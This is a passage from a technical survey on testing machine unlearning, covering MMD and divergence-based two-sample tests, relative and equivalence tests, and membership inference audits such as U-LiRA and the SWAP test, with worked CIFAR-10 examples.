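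Newer work tries to reduce the computation that evaluation requires. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) makes the audit more efficient by estimating each example's privacy risk with an attack that uses altered copies of the example. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) tests whether the edited model still depends statistically on the forgotten data, without using retrained models. This is a narrower test than checking whether the edited model matches a retrained one.

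## Comparing whole output distributions

The competition's ε̂ and KLoM compare models one picture at a time. Suppose each retrained model has a 50% chance of recognising each of two forgotten pictures, independently, so about a quarter of them recognise both. If half the edited models recognise both pictures and the other half recognise neither, the edited and retrained models match on each picture but not on the pair. To detect this, a tester has to compare the models' whole lists of scores. Histograms are impractical for this because sorting ten scores into 20 bins each creates about ten trillion cells. Kernel tests avoid binning by comparing models in pairs.

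### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two observations are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / b²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the observations and b, the *bandwidth*, sets how quickly similarity fades. With a bandwidth of 10 points, two models whose scores are 4 points apart have a similarity of 0.85. At 8 points it is 0.53, and at 19 points only 0.03.

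If two groups come from the same distribution, a model should on average be as similar to members of the other group as to members of its own. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed into a test, measures any shortfall:

MMD² = (average similarity within group 1) + (average similarity within group 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

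In the six-model example, the retrained models scored 60, 64 and 71, and the edited models scored 68, 75 and 79. The average similarity is 0.588 within each group and 0.468 between the two groups, so MMD² is 0.588 + 0.588 − 2 × 0.468 = 0.240.

The permutation test works as before. There are ten ways to split the six scores into two groups of three, and only one gives a larger MMD² than the real split. It puts the three lowest scores against the three highest, for a value of 0.761. The p-value is therefore 2/10 = 0.20, the same as for the difference in averages. (Six of the splits give negative values. The formula leaves out each model's similarity to itself, which makes the estimate correct on average but lets it fall below zero.)

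MMD adds the most to a comparison of averages when the averages agree. In the earlier example, retrained models all gave the label "chair" a probability near 50%, while the edited models were split between about 10% and about 90%. With the same bandwidth, MMD² is about 1.36, out of a possible 2. Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some other kernels lack this property. For example, a second-degree polynomial kernel can't distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance.

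The "maximum" in the name comes from an equivalent definition of MMD as the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any sufficiently smooth function of the scores can produce. The function that produces this largest difference, called the *witness function*, shows where the groups differ. Up to a scale factor, its value at any score is that score's average similarity to the retrained models' scores minus its average similarity to the edited models' scores. In the example, this difference is 0.50 at a score of 60, −0.04 at 70 and −0.50 at 79.

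The bandwidth matters a great deal in practice. With a bandwidth of a thousand points, all models look almost equally similar, and MMD measures little more than the difference in averages. With a bandwidth of a tenth of a point, hardly any two models look similar, and the test needs very large samples.

With hundreds of models per group, nobody can try every split, so the tester draws B of them at random. The p-value is then (1 + the number of random splits with a value at least as large as the real split's) / (B + 1), which keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a test that needs no random splits and runs hundreds of times faster, but loses about a factor of √2 in power. For unlearning, the time saved is usually not worth the lost power, because training the models takes far more computation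 than shuffling their scores.

### Tests built on the density ratio

Ribero and colleagues start from the density ratio r(x), which is how many times more likely an outcome x is among edited models than among retrained ones. An *f-divergence* applies a function f to this ratio and averages the result over the retrained models. The function f(r) = r log r gives the KL divergence, (r − 1)² gives the χ² divergence, and max(r − e^ε, 0) gives the hockey-stick divergence from the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning.

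These functions give very different weights to the same difference. The table compares two edits that each increase by ten percentage points the share of models that classify the mislabelled cat as a chair.

| "Chair" among edited and retrained models | Ratio | KL | χ² | Hockey-stick, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% and 2% | 6.0 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| 62% and 52% | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

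KL and χ² are much larger for the first edit, whose extra models appear where retrained models almost never do. The hockey-stick divergence at ε = 0 is the same for both edits. At ε = 0.1, it counts only the probability above 1.105 times that under retraining, which removes more than half of the second edit's difference and almost none of the first's.

The tester first uses a kernel formula to estimate the ratio at any point from that point's similarity to the edited and retrained models. A regularisation setting pulls uncertain estimates towards 1. The tester then uses the estimated ratios to calculate the divergence. For the hockey-stick divergence, the tester finds the models whose estimated ratio is at least e^ε, and subtracts e^ε times their share of the retrained group from their share of the edited group. If these models make up 60% of the edited group and 40% of the retrained group,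 the result at ε = 0.1 is 0.60 − 1.105 × 0.40 = 0.158. Finally, the tester shuffles the group labels, repeats the calculation, and compares the original result with those from the shuffled labels.

Choosing the bandwidth and regularisation on the tested data could produce false positives, as the search for the best threshold did in the competition's method. Ribero and colleagues combine the results for five bandwidths and six regularisation settings, and repeat the whole search for every shuffle, so a wider search raises the value needed for significance as well as the statistic.

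### Which differences each test detects

The experiments include DrMMD, a regularised version of χ², and KALE, a regularised version of KL. One benchmark, from particle physics, involves detecting a small bump on an energy spectrum that falls off exponentially. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which each test detected the bump, with 5,000 samples per group and a false positive rate of 2.3%.

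| Bump | MMD | DrMMD | KALE | Hockey-stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 extra events per 2,000, at low energy | 62% | 11% | 32% | 25% |
| 7 extra events per 2,000, in a very narrow band | 3% | 22% | 33% | 2% |
| 10 extra events per 2,000, where the spectrum is nearly empty | 4% | 32% | 54% | 3% |

MMD was the best at detecting the large bump but almost entirely missed the two small ones. It also did best on another benchmark, which added a smooth ripple to a uniform distribution. A trace of a forgotten picture may look more like the small bumps, with a few edited models behaving in a way that retrained models almost never do. Ribero gives the example of a model that behaves normally except for producing one telltale output under a very exact prompt.

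A tester who doesn't know what kind of difference to expect can combine the tests. One such combination, f-Agg, corrects for running several tests at once and came second to MMD in the ripple benchmark.

The hockey-stick test has little power by comparison, and Ribero and colleagues don't recommend it for general use. They ran it on six mechanisms that violate a privacy guarantee, and even with 5,000 samples it flagged three of them less than 20% of the time, although an older hockey-stick test never flagged those three. The advantage of the hockey-stick test is its tolerance ε, which the other tests don't have.

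### False alarms on retrained models

Ribero and colleagues then tested edits on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network with two convolutional layers for ten passes over the data, in batches of 128, and chose ten pictures at random as the forget set. Each procedure produced 5,000 models, and each model contributed ten numbers. They split the models into ten groups of 500 to repeat every test ten times.

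The four edits were fine-tuning on the retain set, pruning the neurons that responded most to the forgotten pictures, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), and random labelling. Each edit changed only the network's last two layers. Two further groups of models were retrained without the forget set, one with batches of 256 and the other for five passes instead of ten. The table shows how often each test rejected a match with the standard retrained models.

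| Models tested | MMD, ε = 0 | DrMMD, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0 | KALE, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SSD | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Random labelling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained, half the passes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Retrained, larger batches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

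At zero tolerance, three of the four tests rejected every model every time, including the models that had never seen the forgotten pictures. A tester therefore can't determine from these rejections whether leftover data or a new batch size is responsible.

KALE rarely rejected the null hypothesis. Ribero and colleagues suggest that its optimisation may be too hard in ten dimensions, or that the logarithm of the ratio may be numerically unstable here. The other tests found a difference every time in the models where KALE's rejection rate was zero, so those zeros are not evidence of a match. An auditor using only KALE would have passed pruning, SSD and random labelling.

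With a tolerance of 0.1, the test no longer rejected most of the edits, but it still rejected retrained models. It rejected models retrained with half as many passes every time, although they can't contain any trace of the forget set, and rejected pruned models once in ten. These rates are rough because each comes from only ten repetitions. The 95% interval for larger batches, which had a rejection rate of 40%, runs from 12% to 74%, and the interval for pruning reaches 45%, so the results don't establish that larger batches changed the models more than pruning did.

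The last column has another weakness. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* that permutation thresholds lose their guarantee once the null hypothesis allows some difference. Shuffling is valid only if the two groups are interchangeable, and groups that differ are not, even when the difference is within the tolerance.

Suppose 22.1% of edited models and 20% of retrained ones call the cat a chair. This is the largest ratio that ε = 0.1 permits, so the null hypothesis is true. With 5,000 models per group, shuffling brings both shares close to 21%, and a divergence estimated from simple counts is almost always zero. The original, unshuffled groups give a value above zero about half the time, so the test would reject a true null hypothesis about that often, instead of at most 5% of the time. Some of the rejections at ε = 0.1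 may therefore be errors, at least for models close to the limit.

### Closer to the original or to the retrained model?

Ribero and colleagues propose a test with three groups of models, both to deal with the false alarms and because, as described earlier, common local edits can't be relied on to reach the retrained model. The null hypothesis is that the edited models are at least as close to the retrained models as to the original ones, as measured by MMD. Rejecting it is evidence that the edit failed.

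The method comes from Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), whose *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models* asked which of two generators produces samples closer to real data. The tester computes

z = [MMD²(edited, retrained) − MMD²(edited, original)] / standard error

and rejects at the 5% level if z is above 1.645. Both distances use the same edited models, so their errors are correlated, and the standard error takes this into account. Bounliphone and colleagues found that this gives more power than splitting the shared sample in two to make the distances independent.

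The relative test rejected fine-tuning, pruning and SSD in all ten repetitions. Random labelling was the only edit that passed. The test never rejected either group of unusual retrained models, so the false alarms disappeared in this experiment. Ribero and colleagues stress that they used simplified versions of the edits and did not tune them, so the results should not be used to rank the published methods.

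### What an edit can pass with

Bounliphone and colleagues checked their test by moving one Gaussian distribution step by step from a second towards a third. The p-values switched abruptly from near 1 to near 0 around the midpoint. For unlearning, this means an edited model can pass the test after moving only about half the distance from the original model to the retrained one.

Suppose original models give the recorded labels of the ten pictures an average probability of 98%, and retrained models 60%. If all the groups have the same spread, an edit that lowers the average to 78% passes, because 78% is closer to the retrained models' average (18 points away) than to the originals' (20 points away). Yet the edited models keep 47% of the extra confidence that came from training on the pictures. If the standard deviation in each group is 5 points, a tester who labels every model above 69% "edited"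 and the rest "retrained" is wrong only 3.6% of the time, so ε is at least 3.3. Training more models would not change the test's result, because the edit meets its criterion.

An edit that lowers the average too far also passes. At an average of 10%, the edited models are 50 points from the retrained ones but 88 from the originals.

With a Gaussian kernel, a ruined model can pass simply because the retrained models vary more than the originals, which is unrelated to forgetting. Once the ruined model's scores are far from both other groups, the similarities between groups are practically zero, and MMD² depends only on the similarities within groups. Suppose these average 0.9 among edited models, 0.9 among originals, which are all confident, and 0.5 among retrained models. MMD² is then 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 to the retrained models and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 to the originals, so the ruined model counts as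 closer to the retrained group.

It is therefore unclear how much the pass for random labelling means. Training on wrong labels can overshoot. But the hockey-stick test at ε = 0.1 never rejected random labelling either, which is consistent with a fairly close match, although that test often misses differences.

An edit can also pass because the test has low power, since the null hypothesis is that the edit worked. Suppose that for a failed edit, the two values of MMD² truly differ by 0.1, and the standard error is 0.02 with 500 models per group. The test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis. With five models per group, the standard error is ten times as large, and by the normal approximation the failed edit passes about 87% of the time. Swapping the hypotheses, as an equivalence test does, would fix this but would not move the midpoint.

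The relative test can still raise false alarms. If a developer retrained for many more passes, the new models might become more confident about all cats, including the ten they never saw, and reach an average of 85%. That is closer to the originals' 98% than to the reference's 60%, so the new models would fail the test.

So far the relative test exists only for MMD, which missed the small bumps. Extending it to the other divergences requires working out how their estimates vary jointly, which Ribero and colleagues leave to future work.

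### Setting a margin for whole distributions

An equivalence test avoids the midpoint because it requires the edited models to be near the retrained ones, wherever the originals are. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) extends equivalence testing from averages to whole distributions. Its null hypothesis is that the MMD between two groups is at least a margin θ.

One version assumes that the estimated MMD² is approximately normal. That approximation fails as the true distance approaches zero, so when θ is small the test declares too many matches. The other version uses the triangle inequality, which guarantees that the true distance is no more than the measured distance plus the sampling error of each group. Liu and Gandy estimate those errors by resampling and declare a match only if the measured distance plus the estimated errors is below θ. If θ is 0.30, the measured MMD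 is 0.15 and the estimated errors add up to 0.10, the groups pass. With fewer models the errors might add up to 0.20, and the groups would fail. This version controls false matches better but has less power.

Choosing θ is harder than choosing a margin for accuracy, because an MMD of 0.30 has no everyday meaning. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin that gives the test a chosen power. But that margin depends on how many models the tester has, not on how large a difference would be harmless. The same MMD can also mean different things for different distributions. Zhou and colleagues built pairs of distributions with exactly the same MMD and found that, with 50 observations per group, the more tightly clustered pairs were much easier to tell apart.

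Zhou and colleagues base the tolerance on the distance between a reference pair already considered acceptably close. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, that pair could be models retrained with batch sizes of 128 and 256. An edited model would then pass only if its distance from the standard retrained models were smaller than the distance produced by this harmless change in batch size. The developer would have to specify the pair in advance, because a more drastic change, such as training for half as long, might justify a much looser tolerance.

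### A match with some valid retraining

Ribero and colleagues also describe a null hypothesis that fits the informal claim better, namely that the edited models have the same distribution as models retrained on the retain set by *some* procedure, whatever its batch size or number of passes. Statisticians call this a *composite* null hypothesis because many distributions satisfy it. Under it, neither of the unusual retrained groups would count as a failure. Ribero and colleagues regard a practical test of it as an open problem.

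Such tests exist for simpler families of distributions. *Composite Goodness-of-fit Tests with Kernels* (Key, Gretton and colleagues, 2021) tests whether data come from any member of a family, such as all Gaussians. The method finds the member closest to the data and checks whether even that one is too far away. Because the search makes the distance look smaller than it should, the method sets the threshold by simulating new data from the closest member and repeating the search on each simulated set.

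Key and colleagues assume a family of distributions that is described by a fixed list of parameters and changes smoothly with them. Retraining doesn't meet these conditions, because training procedures also differ in discrete ways, such as the choice of optimiser. Sampling each candidate procedure also requires training models, so comparing 20 procedures with 500 models each takes 10,000 training runs before any simulation.

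The family of training procedures must also be restricted, because "arbitrary" procedures include one that ignores the data and outputs the edited model's weights, which would let every edit pass. The looser definitions of certified unlearning have a similar gap.

A developer could settle for a short list of training procedures fixed in advance, test the edited models against each, and reject only if every test rejects. This keeps false positives to at most 5% without further correction, because if the edited models match one procedure on the list, the test against that procedure will wrongly reject at most 5% of the time. But the edited models will pass if even one test is too weak to detect a difference. With many models, the tests can again wrongly reject models retrained with a procedure that isn't on the list. If the list included batch sizes of 128 and 256, the larger-batch models that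 failed in the CIFAR-10 experiment would pass, but models retrained with batches of 200 could still be rejected.

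## Membership inference as a test

A tester can avoid many false alarms by comparing a model's predictions on the forgotten pictures with its predictions on pictures it never saw. A larger batch size can change the predictions on every picture, but a leftover trace of the forget set shows mainly in the predictions on the forgotten ones.

To test an edited model with membership inference, an attacker tries to distinguish forgotten pictures from pictures not used in training. The attacker usually looks for high confidence, because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. A retrained model was trained on neither group. If the tester picks both groups at random from the same source, an attacker can therefore do no better than chance against a perfect edit.

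### One rule for all pictures or one for each

Most studies of unlearning have used a single rule for all pictures, such as a fixed threshold on the model's confidence for calling a picture "forgotten". *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), calls this a *population* attack and compares it with a *per-example* attack, which uses a separate rule for each picture.

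Suppose an edited model keeps some extra confidence in the correct labels of two pictures it was meant to forget, one clear and one blurred. The scores below are averages on the competition's scale, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's confidence in the correct label. Scores vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 1.

| Picture | Average score if never seen | Average score if forgotten |
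|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat | 1 (73% confidence) | 3 (95%) |
| Clear cat | 5 (99.3%) | 7 (99.9%) |

An attacker who uses one confidence threshold for both pictures is right at most 67% of the time, because a model that never saw the clear cat is usually more confident about it than an edited model is about the blurred cat. An attacker who uses separate thresholds, 2 for the blurred cat and 6 for the clear one, is right 84% of the time.

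### U-LiRA step by step

To set a rule for each picture, the attacker needs to know how models score it in both situations. Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, for ordinary membership inference in 2022. Hayes and colleagues adapted it to unlearning as *U-LiRA*. The attacker trains *shadow models*, which imitate the developer's procedure on data the attacker controls:

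1. Train an original model on a dataset that contains the picture, apply the edit to remove the picture, and record the edited model's score for it.
2. Train another model on the same dataset without the picture, and record its score.
3. Repeat both steps many times with new datasets, and fit a bell curve (a Gaussian) to each group of scores.
4. Get the score s that the model under attack gives the picture, and compare the heights of the two curves at s.

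The comparison is the *likelihood ratio*

Λ = N(s; μ_f, σ_f²) / N(s; μ_n, σ_n²)

where N is the height of the bell curve, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forgotten (f) or never-seen (n) scores. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model has forgotten the picture is Λ / (1 + Λ). The attacker answers "forgotten" when this is above one half.

Suppose the model under attack gives the blurred cat a confidence of 90%, a score of 2.2. At that score, the "forgotten" curve has a height of 0.290 and the "never seen" curve 0.194, so Λ is 1.49 and the probability that the image was forgotten is 60%. If the model gave the clear cat the same score, Λ would be about 0.0005, and the attacker would be almost certain that the model was never trained on it.

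By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test has more power at a given false positive rate than one based on the likelihood ratio for everything the attacker can observe. U-LiRA reduces each model to only one score and assumes that the scores follow normal distributions, so a better attack may exist. The competition's estimates of ε start from the same scores but search for thresholds instead of fitting distributions.

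### What U-LiRA found

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. They edited each model 40 times, removing a different random selection of 200 pictures from one class each time, which gave 10,240 edited models. Half were shadow models and half were targets. For each of the 5,000 pictures in the class, the attacker had 128 shadow models edited to remove it and 128 that were never trained on it.

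The "never seen" scores in this experiment came from edited models that had forgotten other pictures, not from retrained models. The test would therefore have missed an edit that lowered confidence equally on forgotten and unseen pictures of the class, even though the edited model would not match a retrained one.

For comparison, Hayes and colleagues ran the best of several common population attacks. It fits a classifier to the model's outputs on half the forgotten pictures and an equal number of unseen ones, then tests the classifier on the rest. This attack has an advantage over U-LiRA because its classifier is trained on correctly labeled outputs from the model under attack.

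Without any edit, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. Two edits, SCRUB and SPARSITY, reduced the common attack's accuracy to below 55%. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original's while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to them. SPARSITY trains further on the retain set with a penalty that drives weights towards zero. For these edits, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the common attack's, so where the common attack was right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right about 58% to 62%. Both attacks ranked the edits similarly. An attack that takes less compute may therefore be enough to choose between edits, even though it understates how much influence the forget set still has after each one.

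These averages cover pictures with very different levels of exposure. Every edit made some forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. The outcome for a single picture also varied with the order of the training data. In one example, the average probability of "forgotten" over 100 edited models was above 90%, but for ten of those models the attacker wrongly concluded that the model had never been trained on the picture.

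Hayes and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's language model PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers and 300 unusual ones. The unusual examples were 100 random strings, 100 items of invented private information, and 100 false or hostile answers. They then removed one group at a time, with either gradient ascent or further training on the retain set. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher throughout ten passes of editing, except on random strings.

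That experiment used only ten edited and ten reference models to fit the curves. The reference models had also trained on none of the 300 unusual examples, while each edited model was supposed to keep 200 of them. Some of the attack's success may come from that difference rather than from traces of the removed group. A later section covers further problems with membership inference on large language models.

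### Overshooting and retained pictures

The random strings became harder to identify, then easier again. After two passes, the scores of forgotten and never-seen strings overlapped heavily. The attack improved from the third pass on, and by the tenth it was as accurate as before the edit. By then, the model assigned the forgotten strings a far lower probability than a model that had never seen them would.

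The blurred cat shows why. Its average score is 1 when a model has never seen it, and the standard deviation is 1. As an edit pushes the score of the forgotten picture down, the accuracy of the best attack on that score changes as follows:

| Average score after the edit | Confidence | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| −1 | 27% | 84% |
| −3 | 5% | 98% |

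The edit should stop at a score of 1, but every picture has its own stopping point, which is the missing targets problem again. Hayes and colleagues tried to stop separately for each random string, dropping a string from the edit once the model gave it no higher probability than models trained without it did. The probabilities of the dropped strings kept falling anyway, probably because the edit was making all random strings less likely. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. This attempt also used models trained without the strings, which a developer normally wouldn't have.

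Edits can also make retained pictures more vulnerable to membership inference. After an edit that combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, U-LiRA identified nearly 70% of the retained pictures more confidently than before. The share was over half for SCRUB and SPARSITY. A likely reason is that these edits train further on the retain set, so the model memorises it more closely.

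This harm to privacy is not by itself evidence that an edited model differs from a retrained one. Hayes and colleagues compared edited models with the originals, but retraining without some examples can also make others more exposed. A tester would have to run the same attack on retrained models before counting the exposure as a failure to match.

More recent work extends the attack to retained data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) finds that retained examples are more exposed when an attacker can query both the original and the edited model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) has the attacker sort examples into forgotten, retained and unseen. Hayes and colleagues had earlier tried a three-way version of U-LiRA and found it at least as accurate as the two-way one, because retained pictures were easy to recognise.

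### When an attack fails

An attack can fail because the edit worked or because the attack was weak. Hayes and colleagues constructed an example in which the scores for forgotten examples had two peaks, with almost the same mean and variance as the single-peaked scores for never-seen examples. The bell curves that U-LiRA fitted to the two sets of scores were nearly identical, and its accuracy was about 58%. When they replaced the bell curves with smoothed histograms, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. For one real CIFAR-10 picture, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%. A tester using only the bell curves would have reported a perfect match for that picture.

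A tester should run the attack on the original model before interpreting its failure on the edited one. If the attack is right 78% of the time on the original and 51% of the time after the edit, the edit has removed most of the signal that this attack uses. If the attack also fails on the original, the test had no power.

The number of guesses also matters. With 400 independent guesses, a 95% interval around an accuracy of 51% runs from about 46% to 56%, so the result is consistent with both pure guessing and a modest leak.

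A failed attack can't establish a small ε, even with millions of guesses, because it limits only what an attacker can learn about the tested pictures using that method and the outputs it examined.

### Why attack accuracy needs a baseline

An attack can score above or below 50% accuracy even on a retrained model, although testers often report accuracy and treat 50% as the ideal. For example, if the forget set contains more clear pictures than the unseen set, an attack that relies on confidence will seem to succeed even though the model saw neither set. Cadet and colleagues found a related problem, in which an attack flagged the same pictures whatever the seed, though the model had not trained on them.

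In *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, for example, Tu, Hu and Ma (2025) measured an attack by its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random forgotten picture as more likely to be a member than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In one group of models, the AUC was 0.521 after retraining without the forget set and 0.512 after SalUn, an edit that changes only the weights most sensitive to that set. The gap is small, but if a lower AUC meant more complete removal, SalUn would have removed the data better than never training on it, which is impossible.

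Subtracting an attacker's accuracy on a retrained model from its accuracy on the edited model can hide real traces of the forget set. Suppose the attacker labels a picture "forgotten" whenever the model's confidence is above 90%. A retrained model gives 97% to a clear picture of a cat in the forget set and 60% to a blurred, unseen one, so the attacker is right about both. If the edit leaves extra confidence in the clear picture, the attacker can't become any more accurate, so the difference is zero however large the trace.

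### The unlearning inference game

Tu and colleagues solve this by letting forgotten and unseen pictures trade places. They describe the test as a game between a developer and an attacker, a standard device in cryptography:

1. Divide the data at random into a retain set R, a forget set F and an unseen set T, with F and T the same size.
2. The developer trains on R and F together, and then applies the edit to remove F.
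3. The attacker gets access to the edited model and to pictures that come either all from F or all from T, and guesses which.

For one split s, let a_s be the probability that the attacker answers "forgotten" when the pictures come from F, and b_s the probability of the same answer when they come from T. The attacker's *advantage* is

Adv = | average of (a_s − b_s) over all splits |

An attacker's advantage is 0 if the attacker learns nothing and 1 if the attacker is always right. Tu and colleagues define the *unlearning quality* of an edit as 1 minus the largest advantage of any computationally efficient attacker.

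Every attacker has an advantage of exactly zero against retraining. The proof pairs each split (R, F, T) with the split (R, T, F). A retrained model depends only on R, so both splits produce the same distribution of models, and the attacker's answer for any given picture has the same probabilities in both. Swapping F and T therefore turns a − b into b − a, and the two terms cancel.

The attacker with the 90% threshold shows how this works:

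| Model | Clear cat forgotten, blurred cat unseen | Blurred cat forgotten, clear cat unseen | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Edited | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 |

With the retrained model, the attacker is right about both pictures in one split and wrong about both in the other. After forgetting the blurred cat, the edited model gives it a confidence of 92%, compared with 60% if the model had never seen the picture. The attacker therefore flags the blurred cat when it is forgotten, so the right and wrong answers no longer cancel out.

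The proof assumes only that the retraining procedure does not use F or T, so models retrained with larger batches, or for half as many passes, also have zero advantage. The test therefore avoids the false alarms of the two-sample tests, but zero advantage does not show that the models match. An edit that replaced every weight with a random number would also have zero advantage, so a tester has to check the model's accuracy separately.

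### The SWAP test

Training a model for every possible split is impractical, so the *SWAP test* uses just one split and its mirror image, which is enough to keep an attacker's advantage against a retrained model at zero. Two arbitrary splits would not be enough, because if some pictures belonged to the forget set in both, an attacker could memorise a list of them and win without looking at the model.

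The test needs no retrained models, but the tester must train an original model on each of the two datasets and edit both models. It also relies on a forget set drawn at random. If one person asks to have all their photographs removed, there may be no comparable unseen set to swap with the forget set.

Tu and colleagues tested seven options and retraining on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet classifier and the strongest of several population attacks. The table shows the resulting advantage and the raw AUC for models trained without differential privacy. Lower is better in both columns, and the ideal is 0 for the advantage and 0.5 for the AUC. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights, mostly to those that matter least for the retain set.

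| Procedure | Advantage in the SWAP test | Raw AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.413 | 0.620 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.372 | 0.701 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.426 | 0.753 |
| Retraining the last layer | 0.424 | 0.752 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.291 | 0.675 |
| SalUn | 0.311 | 0.732 |
| SSD | 0.112 | 0.756 |
| Full retraining | 0.007 | 0.512 |

Retraining scored close to zero, as the proof requires. Changing only the last layer was no better than leaving the model unchanged, presumably because the earlier layers still held information from the forget set.

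SSD has the lowest advantage of any edit in the table but the worst AUC. Tu and colleagues take the low advantage as a sign that SSD is the best of these edits. But an AUC of 0.756 is possible only if some threshold on the attack's scores has an advantage of at least 0.30. The attackers in the SWAP test probably missed that threshold, so SSD probably leaves more of the data's influence behind than its advantage of 0.112 would imply. The swap removes an attacker's bias but doesn't make a weak attacker stronger. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for the unedited model, attributing its advantage of only 0.413 partly to the limits of current attacks.

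Random seeds also add uncertainty because each split had only three models. Fisher forgetting had an advantage of 0.209 in one experiment and 0.096 in another with the same listed settings. The edits ranked in mostly the same order across dataset sizes, network depths and forget-set sizes.

If an edit satisfies (ε, δ)-certified removal, no attacker's advantage in the full game can exceed

2 · [1 − (2 − 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)]

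With δ = 0, this bound is 0.10 at ε = 0.1, but it reaches 1 at ε = 1.1 and is useless beyond that. For a linear model with a certified edit, the measured advantage fell from 0.010 at ε = 0.8 to 0.003 at ε = 0.3, compared with 0.002 for retraining. The bounds at those settings are 0.76 and 0.30, so the results are consistent with the guarantee but too far below the bounds to test it.

### Choosing the most exposed examples

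U-LiRA and the SWAP test both used random forget sets, in which most pictures may be easy to forget. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Naderloui, Yan and colleagues instead attacked examples that models are likely to memorise. They also separated two questions that earlier work had treated as one. The first, privacy, is whether an attacker with only the edited model can tell a forgotten example from an unseen one. The second, which they call *efficacy*, is whether a developer who can train reference models can tell the edited model's output on an example from a retrained model's.

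For an edit based on gradient ascent, the attack identified at least 20% of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen images. On short text sequences, it identified up to 54% at the same false positive rate.

Average accuracy would make such an attack look weak. If there are equal numbers of forgotten and unseen pictures, an attacker who flags 20% of the forgotten ones and 1% of the unseen ones, and calls the rest unseen, is right only 59.5% of the time. But about 95% of the flagged pictures really are forgotten ones, so the edit has failed for the people in them. These rates describe examples the researchers selected, and would be lower for a typical deletion request.

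### Attackers who keep the original model

People who have a copy of a released model can keep it after the company publishes an edited version. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) considers an attacker who has the original model and receives a second one, which is either edited or retrained. The paper reports that the attacker can tell which it is for representative edits. One sign was that editing pushed membership attack scores lower than retraining did.

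A deterministic edit, such as the corrected version of SSD, always fails this test if the attacker knows the method and the forget set. The attacker applies the edit to the original model and checks whether the result is identical to the second model. A model retrained from a fresh seed would almost never have exactly the same weights.

This is a stricter standard than (ε, δ)-unlearning. Suppose that models' confidence on some retained picture varies between 40% and 80% depending on the seed, and that the edit leaves this confidence unchanged. As groups, edited and retrained models then match on that picture. But if the original and the second model both give it 78.3%, the attacker can be fairly sure that the second model is an edited copy. To pass, an edit has to remove the resemblance to the original, including the parts that have nothing to do with the forget set.

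That goes well beyond what most deletion requests need. The resemblance proves that the developer edited the model instead of retraining it, which the developer may already have disclosed, but it doesn't necessarily reveal anything about the forgotten data.

### Near-copies of forgotten pictures

An attacker can also look beyond the forgotten pictures themselves. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, train the edited model a little further and observe how it responds, which made their attack up to 1.12 times as accurate as earlier ones on individual examples. Hsu and colleagues, whose experiment with slightly altered pictures came up earlier, leave the model as it is and change the input. They define the *residual knowledge* around a forgotten picture x with label y as

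r = Pr[edited model labels x′ as y] / Pr[retrained model labels x′ as y]

where x′ is a random, slightly altered copy of x. If the edited model recognises 90 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model 75, r is 1.2. A value above 1 suggests a leftover trace, and one below 1 suggests that the edit went too far.

On CIFAR-10, further training on the retain set left r about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent and SSD brought r below 1 even on unaltered pictures. Hsu and colleagues propose an edit that also trains the model not to recognise altered copies. This edit kept r near 1 for very small alterations but pushed it below 1 for larger ones, so it can also overshoot.

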